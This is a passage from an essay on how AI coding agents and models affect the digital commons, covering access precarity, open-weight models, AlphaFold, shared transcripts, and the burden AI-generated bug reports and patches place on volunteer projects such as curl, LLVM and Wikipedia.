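An answer on Stack Overflow does well on reach, lasting access and publication. Anyone can read it, and because the site has long let people copy its archive, the answer could remain available even if the company that runs the site closed. A paid coding agent reaches millions of people, but its owner can cut them off, and whatever they work out with it stays private unless they publish it. An expensive tool that only ten scientists can afford does badly on reach but well on publication if they publish everything they find.

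Permanence and publication matter because they affect who will be able to use the knowledge later, including people who never subscribed. Defenders of the services can reply that a commons matters only because it helps people, so nobody should mind if a private service helps them more. That is a good reply about the present, but it leaves out these later users.

### Vincent and Pham's "quasi-enclosure"

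Vincent and Pham accept much of the defenders' case. They think coding agents are more useful to more people than what came before, and they doubt that many users would swap a Claude Code account for a raw copy of Stack Exchange's archive. They worry about what happens to the knowledge people produce while using these agents. Someone who would once have asked a public question now solves the problem with an agent, and the transcript of the session goes to the company's servers.

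Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure". They take the term from the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who used it in Phenomenal World (2020) for technology companies' practical control of data they do not formally own. In Vincent and Pham's version, the enclosure is incomplete because users often have copies of their transcripts, and because a company that trains its next model on transcripts passes some of the knowledge on to everyone who uses that model. For example, a programmer in Lagos may benefit from a bug that someone fixed in Lyon.

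Vincent and Pham describe AI services as subsidised club goods. For now, companies sell access cheaply or give it away, so the benefits spread much as they would from a public good. But a company can end the subsidy or redirect the service to other customers. They imagine a company that drops its $200-a-month plan and offers only $100,000 packages to managers who want to replace their workers.

Strictly, enclosure means taking over something that people already share, and the old answers are still on Stack Overflow. The companies have gained control of new material that people might otherwise have published. "Diversion" describes this better, but diversion is harder to prove because it depends on what people would have done without AI.

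### One bug fix in four possible worlds

Vincent and Pham use a simple model to separate AI's effect on how much people produce from its effect on where the results go. *E*, for energy, is people's capacity and willingness to do knowledge work and contribute the results. *C*, the commons score, is the share of those results that ends up in the commons. Better AI can raise *E*, while *C* depends mainly on how companies design their products and what they do with the data. Two equally good models could therefore have opposite effects on *C* if transcripts from one went to a public collection and transcripts from the other went to a private one.

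Suppose an update makes a popular software library misread dates, and a programmer works out how to fix it.

**Low E, low C.** Few people still investigate such bugs, and this programmer leaves the fix in a private transcript, so the next person with the same bug starts from nothing. Vincent and Pham expect AI companies in this scenario to depend on small groups of paid workers for new training data.

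When E is low and C is high, the programmer posts the fix and anyone can find it. But so few people do this kind of work that the public archive covers a shrinking share of new problems.

Access to a company's service can help many people while adding little to the commons. If a thousand people use AI agents to fix the same bug and every fix stays in a private transcript, they all have working software. If the company trains on the transcripts, its next model may avoid the bug, but people without access to that model learn nothing from the fixes, and outsiders cannot check them.

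When E and C are both high, one of the thousand posts the fix early on. The others find it, either themselves or through their agents, and spend the afternoon on something else.

The last case shows a problem with defining C as a share of everything people produce. Knowledge is non-rival, so one public post is enough to add a fix to the commons. If 999 people kept the same fix private and one published it, C would be 0.1 per cent, yet the commons would have the whole fix. C would be better defined as the share of distinct discoveries that become public.

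Even with that correction, a rise in E may or may not outweigh a fall in C. Suppose programmers used to make 100 distinct discoveries a month and published 80. If AI raised the total to 300 but they published only 20 per cent, the commons would receive 60, a quarter less than before, although people would collectively know three times as much. If they published 30 per cent, it would receive 90, more than the original 80.

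Vincent and Pham think the present looks most like high E and low C. The measured gains in coding support high E, at least for experienced programmers. The collapse in Stack Overflow questions fits low C, but nobody has measured C, and it probably differs between kinds of knowledge. When someone uses an agent to repair an open-source library, the repaired code usually goes into a public repository even if the transcript does not. The public loses the explanation of what the programmer tried, what failed and why. Code written inside companies was already mostly private before AI.

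### How precarious access is

Events in 2026 support Vincent and Pham's warning that access to a model can disappear suddenly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that, days after the model came back, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge by use, but postponed the change after complaints.

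A company can also make a model less useful without withdrawing it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, the day after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic backed down over hidden limits on the model's abilities, which AI researchers and developers had called "secret sabotage". Companies also keep some models from the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1 was generally available by September, but only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.1. There may be good safety reasons for that restriction, but it still limits the model's reach.

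Prices have moved in both directions. Google's price for Gemini 4 Argon doubled on 1 December, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, when a promotion ended, according to Google Cloud. The paid price of a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, will double on 1 January, though Google also lists a free tier for it. Over the same period, Anthropic cut the prices of its best public model to $8 and $40, from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. In October, OpenAI dropped a planned cut in usage limits and raised them instead, McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. A month later it was testing a shared allowance that heavy users may exhaust sooner, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner*.

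Valuing a subscription at the prices companies charge developers exaggerates the subsidy, because those prices include a profit. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran coding tasks on subscriptions until it reached their limits. TechSpot reports that a $200 ChatGPT plan provided up to $14,000 of use at developer prices, and a $200 Claude plan up to $8,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated that OpenAI breaks even when subscribers use 5.7 per cent of that plan's allowance, and Anthropic at about 10 per cent. On those estimates, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost OpenAI about $3,500 and Anthropic about $2,000, roughly a quarter of the value at developer prices.

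This helps reconcile two accounts of the companies' finances. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) said that AI labs effectively lose money on every complex query, while the research group Epoch AI concluded that running the models probably earns a decent gross margin and that other costs cause the losses. A company can lose heavily on its busiest subscribers and still make money on the rest. The busiest tend to be people who run coding agents for hours, so cheap coding is among the offers most at risk. Copilot has already begun charging by the amount of computing people use, starting on 1 June. Before that, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, which GitHub (2026) called "no longer sustainable".

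So access to any particular service is precarious, as Vincent and Pham say. Access to AI coding in general is much more secure, because customers can switch. TechSpot describes a start-up, Lindy, that moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4, an open-weight model, and says it saved millions of dollars. A more likely danger than losing access altogether is a widening gap between people who can use the strongest models and people who have to use older or cheaper ones. Competition between suppliers does not make transcripts any more public, because each company can still keep its own private.

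### What open-weight models return

Open-weight models pass the permanence test because their developers cannot recall downloaded copies. These models are also nearly as capable as the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that closed models had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average gap in 2026 at four months.

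Its predecessor, Kimi K3, shows how releasing the weights can widen access. Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese company that made it, stopped taking new subscribers three days after launch because it had run out of computing power. The weights, unlike computing power, are non-rival, so once Moonshot published them, other companies could run the model on their own machines. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters in an enthusiastic article, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. Most people will therefore still depend on a company to run the model, but they can choose which one.

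Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included enough information about its data to satisfy the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Outsiders can use and change these models but cannot rebuild them or find out whose work went into them. Garrido-Merchán lists "openwashing", or calling something open while withholding important parts, among the main threats to shared AI. A developer can also stop releasing new versions. Downloaded copies would keep working, but their information about software would become increasingly outdated.

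Some developers have released nearly everything. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and training code. The Common Pile project published two models, called Comma, along with the collection of openly licensed text used to train them, so anyone can inspect their training data. But when the Comma models came out in 2025, they performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023, so people who chose them for their openness had to accept considerably less capable models.

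### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

AlphaFold is probably the clearest case of an AI company returning new knowledge to the commons it drew on. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 scientists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, which anyone may use for free. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind used about 170,000 of these structures to train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of molecules in its chain.

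In 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted protein structures. A year later it covered more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every experimental structure in the training data. Its licence requires only credit and allows commercial use. The database therefore does well on reach, permanence and publication. Most of its entries were also new, since nobody had determined those structures by experiment. However, some parts of the predictions are unreliable, and biologists still need to check the most important predictions by experiment.

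DeepMind was less open with the next version. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code and offered a website with a daily limit and a ban on commercial use. After scientists protested, it published the code that November, but gave the parameters only to academics who applied for them. The earlier database remained free, so that contribution lasted, but it had not committed DeepMind to sharing later versions on the same terms.

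AlphaFold's results were also unusually easy to share. The shapes of natural proteins are facts about the world, so DeepMind could calculate them once for everybody, and publishing them exposed nobody's secrets. A coding agent produces something different for each customer, often from private files, so its owner could not simply publish the results.

| | Reach | Permanence | New knowledge made public | Kept back |
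|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subscription to a closed model** | Wide, but the best models cost more | Owner can withdraw it | Only if users publish | Weights, data, transcripts |
| **Kimi K3** | Wide, through several hosts | Copies are permanent | Weights and a technical report; otherwise up to users | Training data |
| **Comma** | Wide, but the model is weaker | Copies are permanent | Weights and data; otherwise up to users | Very little |
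| **AlphaFold database** | Anyone | Copies are permanent | Yes, over 200 million predictions | Nothing important, but later models are restricted |

A subscription therefore gives something back to its users, and to the commons when those users publish. The other three each give the public something it can keep.

### Data portability and shared transcripts

Vincent and Pham propose making it easier for people to take their data out of AI services, whether through legal requirements, company policies or users' own organising. European data protection law already gives people a right to obtain personal data they have supplied to a company and move it elsewhere. Moving data this way makes it easier to leave a service that becomes expensive, which helps with permanence. It does little for publication, because an exported transcript stays private unless the user shares it.

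*The Coding Agent Data Deal*, a newsletter post that compared the companies' terms in January 2026, notes that coding agents normally leave full transcripts on the user's machine. Moving the data is therefore not the main obstacle, but users had less control over the companies' copies. People who let Anthropic train on their Claude Code sessions agreed to five years' storage, and those who refused still had theirs stored for 30 days. None of the major coding agents seemed to let ordinary subscribers delete a single transcript from the company's servers.

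Some developers have begun to publish logs of their own sessions with coding agents. Without such logs, only the companies could study how people and agents work together in practice. *SWE-chat* (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had chosen to make their logs public. That is less than a twentieth of the 400,000 sessions that Anthropic could draw on for its study of Claude Code, and it mostly reflects early adopters. But other researchers can reuse it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined part of it with other public logs to study 20,574 sessions, and *SWE-Together* (2026) built a test of coding agents entirely from sessions that people had shared.

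Sharing transcripts can expose secrets, and nobody can recall every copy of a transcript once it has been shared. The *Hub documentation* for Hugging Face, a popular site for AI models and data, warns that uploaded transcripts can contain passwords, private code and personal data. Trace Commons' *An open commons for code agent traces* describes a volunteer project that accepts only work on public code, removes secrets on the contributor's own computer and lets the contributor review the rest before sending it. Automatic cleaning can miss things. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) reused SWE-chat, which its creators had already cleaned, and ran another pass to disguise email addresses and other personal identifiers.

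Transcripts are also a poor substitute for Stack Overflow. A good answer there is short, other users have voted on it, and a search engine can find it. A transcript may run to hundreds of steps, most of them useless to anyone else. Shared transcripts are valuable for research and for training open models, but a programmer with a broken date function needs someone to write up the fix.

*The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests that groups of users could pool their coding-agent transcripts, improve them and sell them back to AI companies. This would give contributors more bargaining power and might get them a fairer return. But it would not enlarge the commons, because data that people sell to one company and withhold from everyone else is still private. Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* suggests a further difficulty with leaving these decisions to individuals, because it argues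 that much of the value and harm of data comes from what it reveals about groups of people. One programmer's transcripts can help to automate the jobs of others who shared nothing.

### Publicly funded models

Vincent and Pham also suggest public computers for running AI models, so that cheap access would not depend on a company's willingness to lose money. Parts of such a system exist. Garrido-Merchán describes American and European programmes that give researchers publicly funded computing power, and the BigScience project, which trained an openly licensed language model with supercomputer access granted by a public body.

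Public access can count as shared even if it is not free. The legal scholar Benkler points out that a resource can have a price and still be open to everyone on the same terms, with people queuing for it rather than bidding against each other. A public AI service could likewise charge everyone the same modest fee and make them wait when it is busy. The wait would be a burden, particularly for people whose work depends on the service.

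A government can withdraw access too, as the June order on Fable 5 showed, and a new administration could cut a public service's budget. Public money therefore protects access best when it pays for models with published weights, such as the Swiss model, because universities, companies and other countries can keep running them if the original funder stops. Paying to keep such models close to the best commercial ones is harder but necessary, because people will not use a public service that is several years behind.

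Garrido-Merchán would also ask who makes the decisions. On this view, a resource is a commons because the people who depend on it decide together how to run it, regardless of how many people use it. Kimi K3 is very widely used, but its users have no say in what Moonshot builds next. Mozilla describes a much smaller project in New Zealand, where a Māori broadcaster builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Outsiders can do less with those recordings than with Kimi K3's weights, but the people who made the recordings decide what happens to them.

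## Deployments that shift costs onto volunteers, and those that help them

The Māori speakers who supplied those recordings have a say in how outsiders use them, but most volunteers have far less say over what strangers do to them with an AI system. Open weights make little difference to that. A deployment is *exploitative* if the deployer gains by burdening people who did not agree to it and cannot easily refuse. The deployer is whoever uses the system in that way, whether a large company or a student with a free account.

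This definition leaves out a lot. A firm that pays its own staff to check AI-written code puts the burden on people who took the job. A newsletter full of generated text is little burden to readers who can unsubscribe. The definition also covers only one way of taking unfair advantage, since people can exploit someone who agreed, as the trader did with the thirsty hiker.

### Why checking costs more than sending

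The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for moving data over the internet. It is in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles, and Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, estimates that it has thirty billion installations. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg said AI had made security reports almost effortless to send, much as it has done for pull requests. Anyone can ask a chatbot to find a flaw and make it sound horrible, then send the result.

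Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw, and that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30. Suppose a report takes a minute to generate and two hours to check. The team would spend 12 hours checking reports for every real flaw if one in six were valid, and 50 hours if one in 25 were. Someone could generate 100 reports in less than two hours, and the team would need 200 hours to check them.

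The curl project also paid for reports of real flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. On the same assumptions, if each report had a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning the minimum, the sender would still average $30 an hour. Stenberg suspected that people were sending reports for the money, and thought the top reward explained why they labelled every flaw critical.

Maintainers cannot easily refuse this work, because a false report may look like a true one until somebody checks it. Critics of AI often tell Stenberg to ignore anything made with it. Stenberg replied in the post *"ignore the slop"* that ignoring a real flaw because of how someone found it would betray curl's users. Some of the maintainers also have paying customers who expect secure releases.

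### How false reports ended curl's bug bounty

In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol web browsers use. The report included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session, but the function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg admitted to an audience that included Brockmeier that he had wasted far too much time on it.

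The team tried several defences. It added a form for senders to disclose whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Ridiculing them in public helped a little. Finally, Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the payments, which had begun in April 2019, would stop on 31 January.

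It is hard to tell whether this worked. On 4 February, Stenberg wrote that early data suggested it might not make much difference. A few weeks later, in *curl security moves again*, he said that the flow had "dried out substantially". But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, so some senders may not have found the new address. On 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

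AI was helping curl throughout this period. Stenberg told a Swedish news site in January that he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, later credited three AI-powered tools with prompting between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months. Unlike older analysers, the tools could detect when a comment contradicted the code beside it, or when curl relied on a wrong assumption about a third-party library. The people who submitted fake reports had access to much the same technology but, unlike the people behind these fixes, did not make sure that the flaws were real.

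### Better reports and more work

The false reports largely stopped in March 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly every report still involved AI, but that most were now very good. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed, he answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By his account, the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15 or 16 per cent, close to the old one in six. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him that they had seen the same trend.

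The end of the bounty therefore accounts for at most part of the improvement. It may have driven away people who wanted quick money, but it cannot explain why the remaining reports became so much better or why their number then rose.

By April, curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. In May the rate was double that of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, said he spent almost every working day on the reports. For each one he had to verify the claim, write a fix, find when the mistake entered the code and draft a public notice. His wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time in his nearly thirty years of work on curl.

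The team then refused all vulnerability reports in July. Within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. The reports resumed in August. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor and moderate flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He wrote in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November. It had published 188 in its entire history up to May.

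An accurate report of a dangerous flaw is not exploitative, even if the person who receives it is exhausted, because the flaw already existed and an attacker might have found it first. Reports of trivial flaws are different because they can bring the sender credit for a discovery without protecting anyone. Stenberg complains that AI models now try bizarre combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, and that senders insist on calling the result a vulnerability even if no real program would ever use the options that way.

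Refusing trivial reports also takes work. Published vulnerabilities receive a number in an international catalogue called CVE, and anyone who disagrees with a project's refusal to issue one can appeal. In February 2026 somebody appealed over a bug that curl had fixed two months earlier. The bug mattered only if a user connected to a web address that began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The catalogue's administrators asked the project to explain its refusal in February, May and June before they agreed with it. Stenberg declined to speculate about why the reporter wanted a number, but the case shows that people can still have reasons to press a weak claim after cash payments end.

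### What Anthropic's models found in curl

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations could use it at first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation, and eventually somebody who already had the model ran it on curl's code for him. The report arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

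After several hours of checking, the security team agreed with one of the five and rated it low in severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty further bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since earlier tools had led to far more fixes. He also pointed out that this comparison was unfair to Mythos because the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs. A week-long review by the security firm Trail of Bits, in cooperation with OpenAI, produced 22 issues, and curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, described the review.

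Later events make Stenberg's verdict look too harsh, at least as a judgement of what Anthropic's models could later do. On 15 September an Anthropic employee reported a flaw that the company's scanning service had found. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg rated it high severity, a rating only two other flaws had received since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

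At the end of October, one of curl's maintainers signed the project up for regular scans by the same service. The service's first email listed 45 vulnerabilities.

| The team's verdict on the 45 findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a fix that would have created the flaw it described | 1 |

Nine in ten of the findings pointed to a genuine problem, so they were very different from the slop of 2025. Handling them still took the maintainers days of hard work, and Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so minor. The scans do not meet the definition of exploitative deployment, because curl asked for them and can stop them. Stopping them might save little work, though, because Stenberg expects that other people with capable models would have found the same flaws and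 reported them anyway.

### LLVM's test for an "extractive" contribution

Pull requests haven't improved as clearly as curl's security reports. In October, Lamb still described a flood of unchecked pull requests at DataFusion. One likely reason is that security claims are easier to test. A sender can now have an AI agent write and run a short program that triggers the flaw, but no such test shows whether a new feature suits a project or whether anyone will want to maintain it in five years.

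LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. The project adopted a policy for all contributions after a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to. They must also be able to answer questions about the work, and must label it if a tool generated a substantial part. LLVM bans agents that post to its forums or code pages without a person's approval.

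The policy uses Nadia Eghbal's term "extractive contribution." A contribution is extractive if reviewing and merging it burdens the project's producers more than it benefits them. The definition applies regardless of who or what wrote the contribution, so a sprawling human-written patch can be extractive, and an AI-written patch with a machine-checked proof of correctness may be well worth reviewing.

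Most beginners' patches would also fail the test if it were applied literally. Suppose a newcomer's patch takes three hours to review and saves the project one hour of work. If one newcomer in ten stays and later contributes 100 hours, the average patch is worth 11 hours to the project, which is more than the three spent on review. But if the newcomer pastes the reviewer's comments into a chatbot, the chance that they will learn enough to stay is close to zero, and the patch is worth only the one hour. This explains why LLVM forbids anyone from using AI to fix the easy problems it labels "good first issue". The project could fix those itself, but it leaves them for people who want to learn.

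LLVM's labelling rule, like curl's form, relies on people telling the truth, but the rest of the policy relies on this less. A maintainer who doubts a contribution can move some of the work back to the sender by pasting in a standard reply that asks them to justify it. The maintainer does not have to prove that AI wrote the contribution. If it does not improve, moderators can lock the discussion.

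### Wikipedia's ban and its smallest editions

English Wikipedia has gone further than LLVM. On 20 March 2026 its editors voted 40 to 2 to prohibit the use of language models to write or rewrite articles (Maiberg, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Complaints about AI-written text had multiplied, and one person quoted by Maiberg said editors "were being overwhelmed".

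Wikipedia's guideline on large language models still lets editors ask a model to polish their own sentences, if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. Editors may also use a model to translate articles from other editions, under separate rules. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the guideline warns against punishing people merely for writing like a chatbot. This protects honest editors, but it means someone has to compare a suspicious article with its sources. Encyclopedia articles have no automatic tests, as much code does, which may be why Wikipedia's editors chose a near-total ban while LLVM's developers only require contributors to check the model's output.

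The English Wikipedia has thousands of active editors, but smaller editions may have only a handful, and people who do not speak the language can now fill them with machine translations. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40 and 60 per cent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. In the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained such text. The "doom spiral" arises because developers train translation models on Wikipedia, which is one of the largest bodies of online text in many of these languages, so errors in its articles may reappear in later translations.

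This is clearly pollution, but it is often not exploitation. Many of the people responsible probably believed they were helping a neglected language, and gained nothing by it. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, is harder to classify. It pays translators monthly stipends to expand Wikipedia and uses language models for most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that volunteers found errors the translations had introduced. The association's aims are charitable, but it paid people to produce the text and left unpaid editors to find its errors.

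Translation models can also help the same communities. Wikipedia's translation service, MinT, runs on openly available models and supports more than 70 languages that comparable services do not, 27 of which have no Wikipedia yet, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24*. A fluent speaker can produce an article much faster by correcting a MinT draft than by starting from scratch, but someone who cannot read the draft cannot tell whether it makes sense.

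### AI that volunteers chose for themselves

Since 2010, Wikipedia's volunteers have used a machine-learning program called ClueBot NG to score new edits to the English edition and undo those that look most like vandalism, often within seconds. ClueBot NG is not generative AI, because it classifies edits rather than generating text. But the Wikimedia Foundation told the court in the OpenAI case that volunteers also use language models to find vandalism and articles that need work. A program that undoes bad edits saves time for the volunteers who would otherwise have to undo them, and those same volunteers suffer if it makes mistakes.

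The curl project uses AI in a similar way. Two AI tools comment on proposed changes alongside human reviewers before the maintainers merge them, and Stenberg says the code would be worse without the tools. If the comments became a nuisance, the maintainers could switch the tools off right away, whereas they have no such control over the chatbots that strangers use.

### Doctorow's case against employers

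The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow thinks critics are wrong to focus on training. In a December 2025 lecture, he divided training into three steps: copying published pages, counting and measuring what is in them, and publishing the results as a model. Search engines, linguists and archivists do similar things, and he wants them to remain free to do so.

Doctorow objects mainly to how employers use AI against workers and customers. A hospital could keep all its radiologists and give each of them a second opinion from an AI system, which would cost more but catch more tumours. Or it could save money by dismissing nine in ten and having the rest approve the AI's readings too quickly to check them properly. Patients would get worse care, and the remaining radiologists would take the blame for any tumours the AI missed. Doctorow calls a person in that position a "reverse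 centaur", meaning a human who serves as a machine's assistant.

Doctorow also does not expect a new right over training to protect artists. A handful of publishers and studios dominate most creative industries, so they could require artists to sign the right over to get work. He would rather workers bargain collectively.

Most open-source maintainers have no employer to bargain with, but one who spends the evening checking a stranger's AI-generated patches is in much the same position as the last radiologist, except unpaid. Employers also contribute to the flood of patches if, as Neil suspects, people send them to impress recruiters. Doctorow's argument therefore extends to volunteers, and it explains why maintainers such as Stenberg can be furious about one use of AI and enthusiastic about another.

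Critics of training can reply that none of these uses would be possible without it. In November 2026, for example, somebody published a version of curl that AI agents had rewritten in Rust, a more modern programming language, at a stated cost of $8,600. According to Stenberg, the agents could do this because AI models had trained on curl's code for years and because curl's volunteers had written thorough documentation and thousands of tests. If a company used such a copy to take away curl's paying customers, the volunteers' own work would have helped it do so.

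That reply is right about the cause, but the same cause also produced the tools that found hundreds of bugs in curl, so the good uses must count too. It also matters whether different training would have prevented the harm. For example, a hospital could still replace its radiologists with a system trained only on scans that patients had agreed to share.

Doctorow's separation of training from deployment holds less well when the same company trains and deploys the model and plans the harm in advance. If a firm trains a model on its support staff's conversations in order to replace them, the training is part of the plan, so the staff have good reason to object to it before anyone loses a job. Most text on the open web is not collected as part of such a plan. For example, whoever trained the early models on curl's code is very unlikely to have intended them to write fake reports about it.

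### Incentives, checking, disclosure and payment

| Use of AI | What the deployer stood to gain | Checked before sending? | Who did the remaining work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports to curl, 2025 | Up to $10,000 | Rarely | Maintainers, who had not agreed |
| Reports to curl since March 2026 | Perhaps credit, but no bounty | Usually | Maintainers, who had not agreed |
| Anthropic's November scan | Possibly publicity and experience | Partly | Maintainers, who had signed up |
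| Machine translation into small languages | Often nothing | Rarely | A few fluent volunteers, if anyone |
| curl's own review tools | Better code | Maintainers check the comments | Maintainers, by choice |

Checking seems to make the most difference to quality. Small-language Wikipedias suffered badly even though many of the people responsible had nothing to gain, so removing bad incentives is not enough. Stenberg's advice to people who report flaws, *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, is mostly about doing more of the work before sending. Stenberg wants senders to write the opening paragraph without AI, include a program that triggers the flaw, propose a fix, and find the earliest version affected. Stenberg adds that anyone who cannot explain the problem in a few sentences still has "homework to do".

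Disclosing AI use helps reviewers decide how closely to look at a submission, which is the purpose LLVM gives for its labels, but it does less than its supporters hope. The people most likely to send bad submissions are also the most likely to hide that they used AI. Disclosure also stops being useful when everyone uses AI, as nearly everyone who reports flaws to curl now does.

Better checking doesn't settle who pays for the review. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each report and paying $20 if the flaw turned out to be real. Senders would break even only if half their reports were confirmed. With 15 per cent confirmed, as at curl in the spring, they would lose an average of $7 a report, and the fee would drive away careful researchers along with careless ones. It would be fairer to refund the fee for any genuine bug. About another 43 per cent of the reports curl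 received in 2026 described ordinary bugs, so more than half of all reports would then cost the sender nothing.

A company that scans other people's code on a large scale could pay for much more of the work itself. Before sending curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, Anthropic could have hired experienced programmers to separate the five real ones from the rest and finish the fixes. The maintainers would still have had to approve the changes, but with far less sorting to do.

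## Adding up the gains and losses

Anthropic's scan gave curl's maintainers days of work and made curl slightly safer for everyone who uses it. Deciding whether it was worthwhile means weighing the maintainers' time against the users' safety. The claim about AI's net effect requires the same kind of weighing for all uses of AI together.

### What a net judgement needs

Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on what would have happened otherwise, the common measure used to compare them, the time span considered, and how gains to some people are weighed against losses to others. People who agree on the facts can reach opposite conclusions if they differ on any one of these.

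Suppose that in one year AI coding tools save 1,000 beginners 20 hours each, and make 100 maintainers spend 100 hours each reviewing bad patches. The beginners save 20,000 hours and the maintainers lose 10,000, for a net gain of 10,000 hours.

That total assumes that the beginners would have saved no time without AI. If ordinary website builders would have saved them 12 hours each, AI accounts for only the other eight. The gain then falls to 8,000 hours, and the total becomes a loss of 2,000.

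Counting hours also gives everyone's time equal value. If a beginner's hour is worth $20 and a maintainer's $60, the original gain is worth $400,000 and the original loss $600,000.

Counting over a longer period can capture slow effects. Suppose the maintainers give up after two years, and users lose 50,000 hours to the neglected code in the third. The first two years produced a gain of 20,000 hours, but the three-year total is a loss of 10,000, even though the beginners are still saving time.

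Adding up everyone's hours also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The first total passes that test, but nobody has to pay the compensation. Each maintainer also loses five times as much as each beginner gains. Someone who thinks volunteers should not bear large losses for strangers' convenience would reject the outcome unless the maintainers were actually compensated.

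### Vibe coding in Koren and colleagues' model

Formal models are useful here because they make these choices explicit. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models developers who write software packages without knowing in advance how good they will be. The developers then publish the packages that will attract enough users to repay the cost of documenting and maintaining them.

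In the basic version, only direct users bring the maintainer a reward, such as a sale or a better reputation. These users read the documentation, report bugs or ask questions in public. People who let an AI agent choose and install the package bring the maintainer no reward.

AI therefore makes packages easier to use, which helps users and also makes new packages easier to write, since programmers build new software from old. But it also reduces the number of direct users, which reduces maintainers' reward.

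The share of use that goes through AI is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

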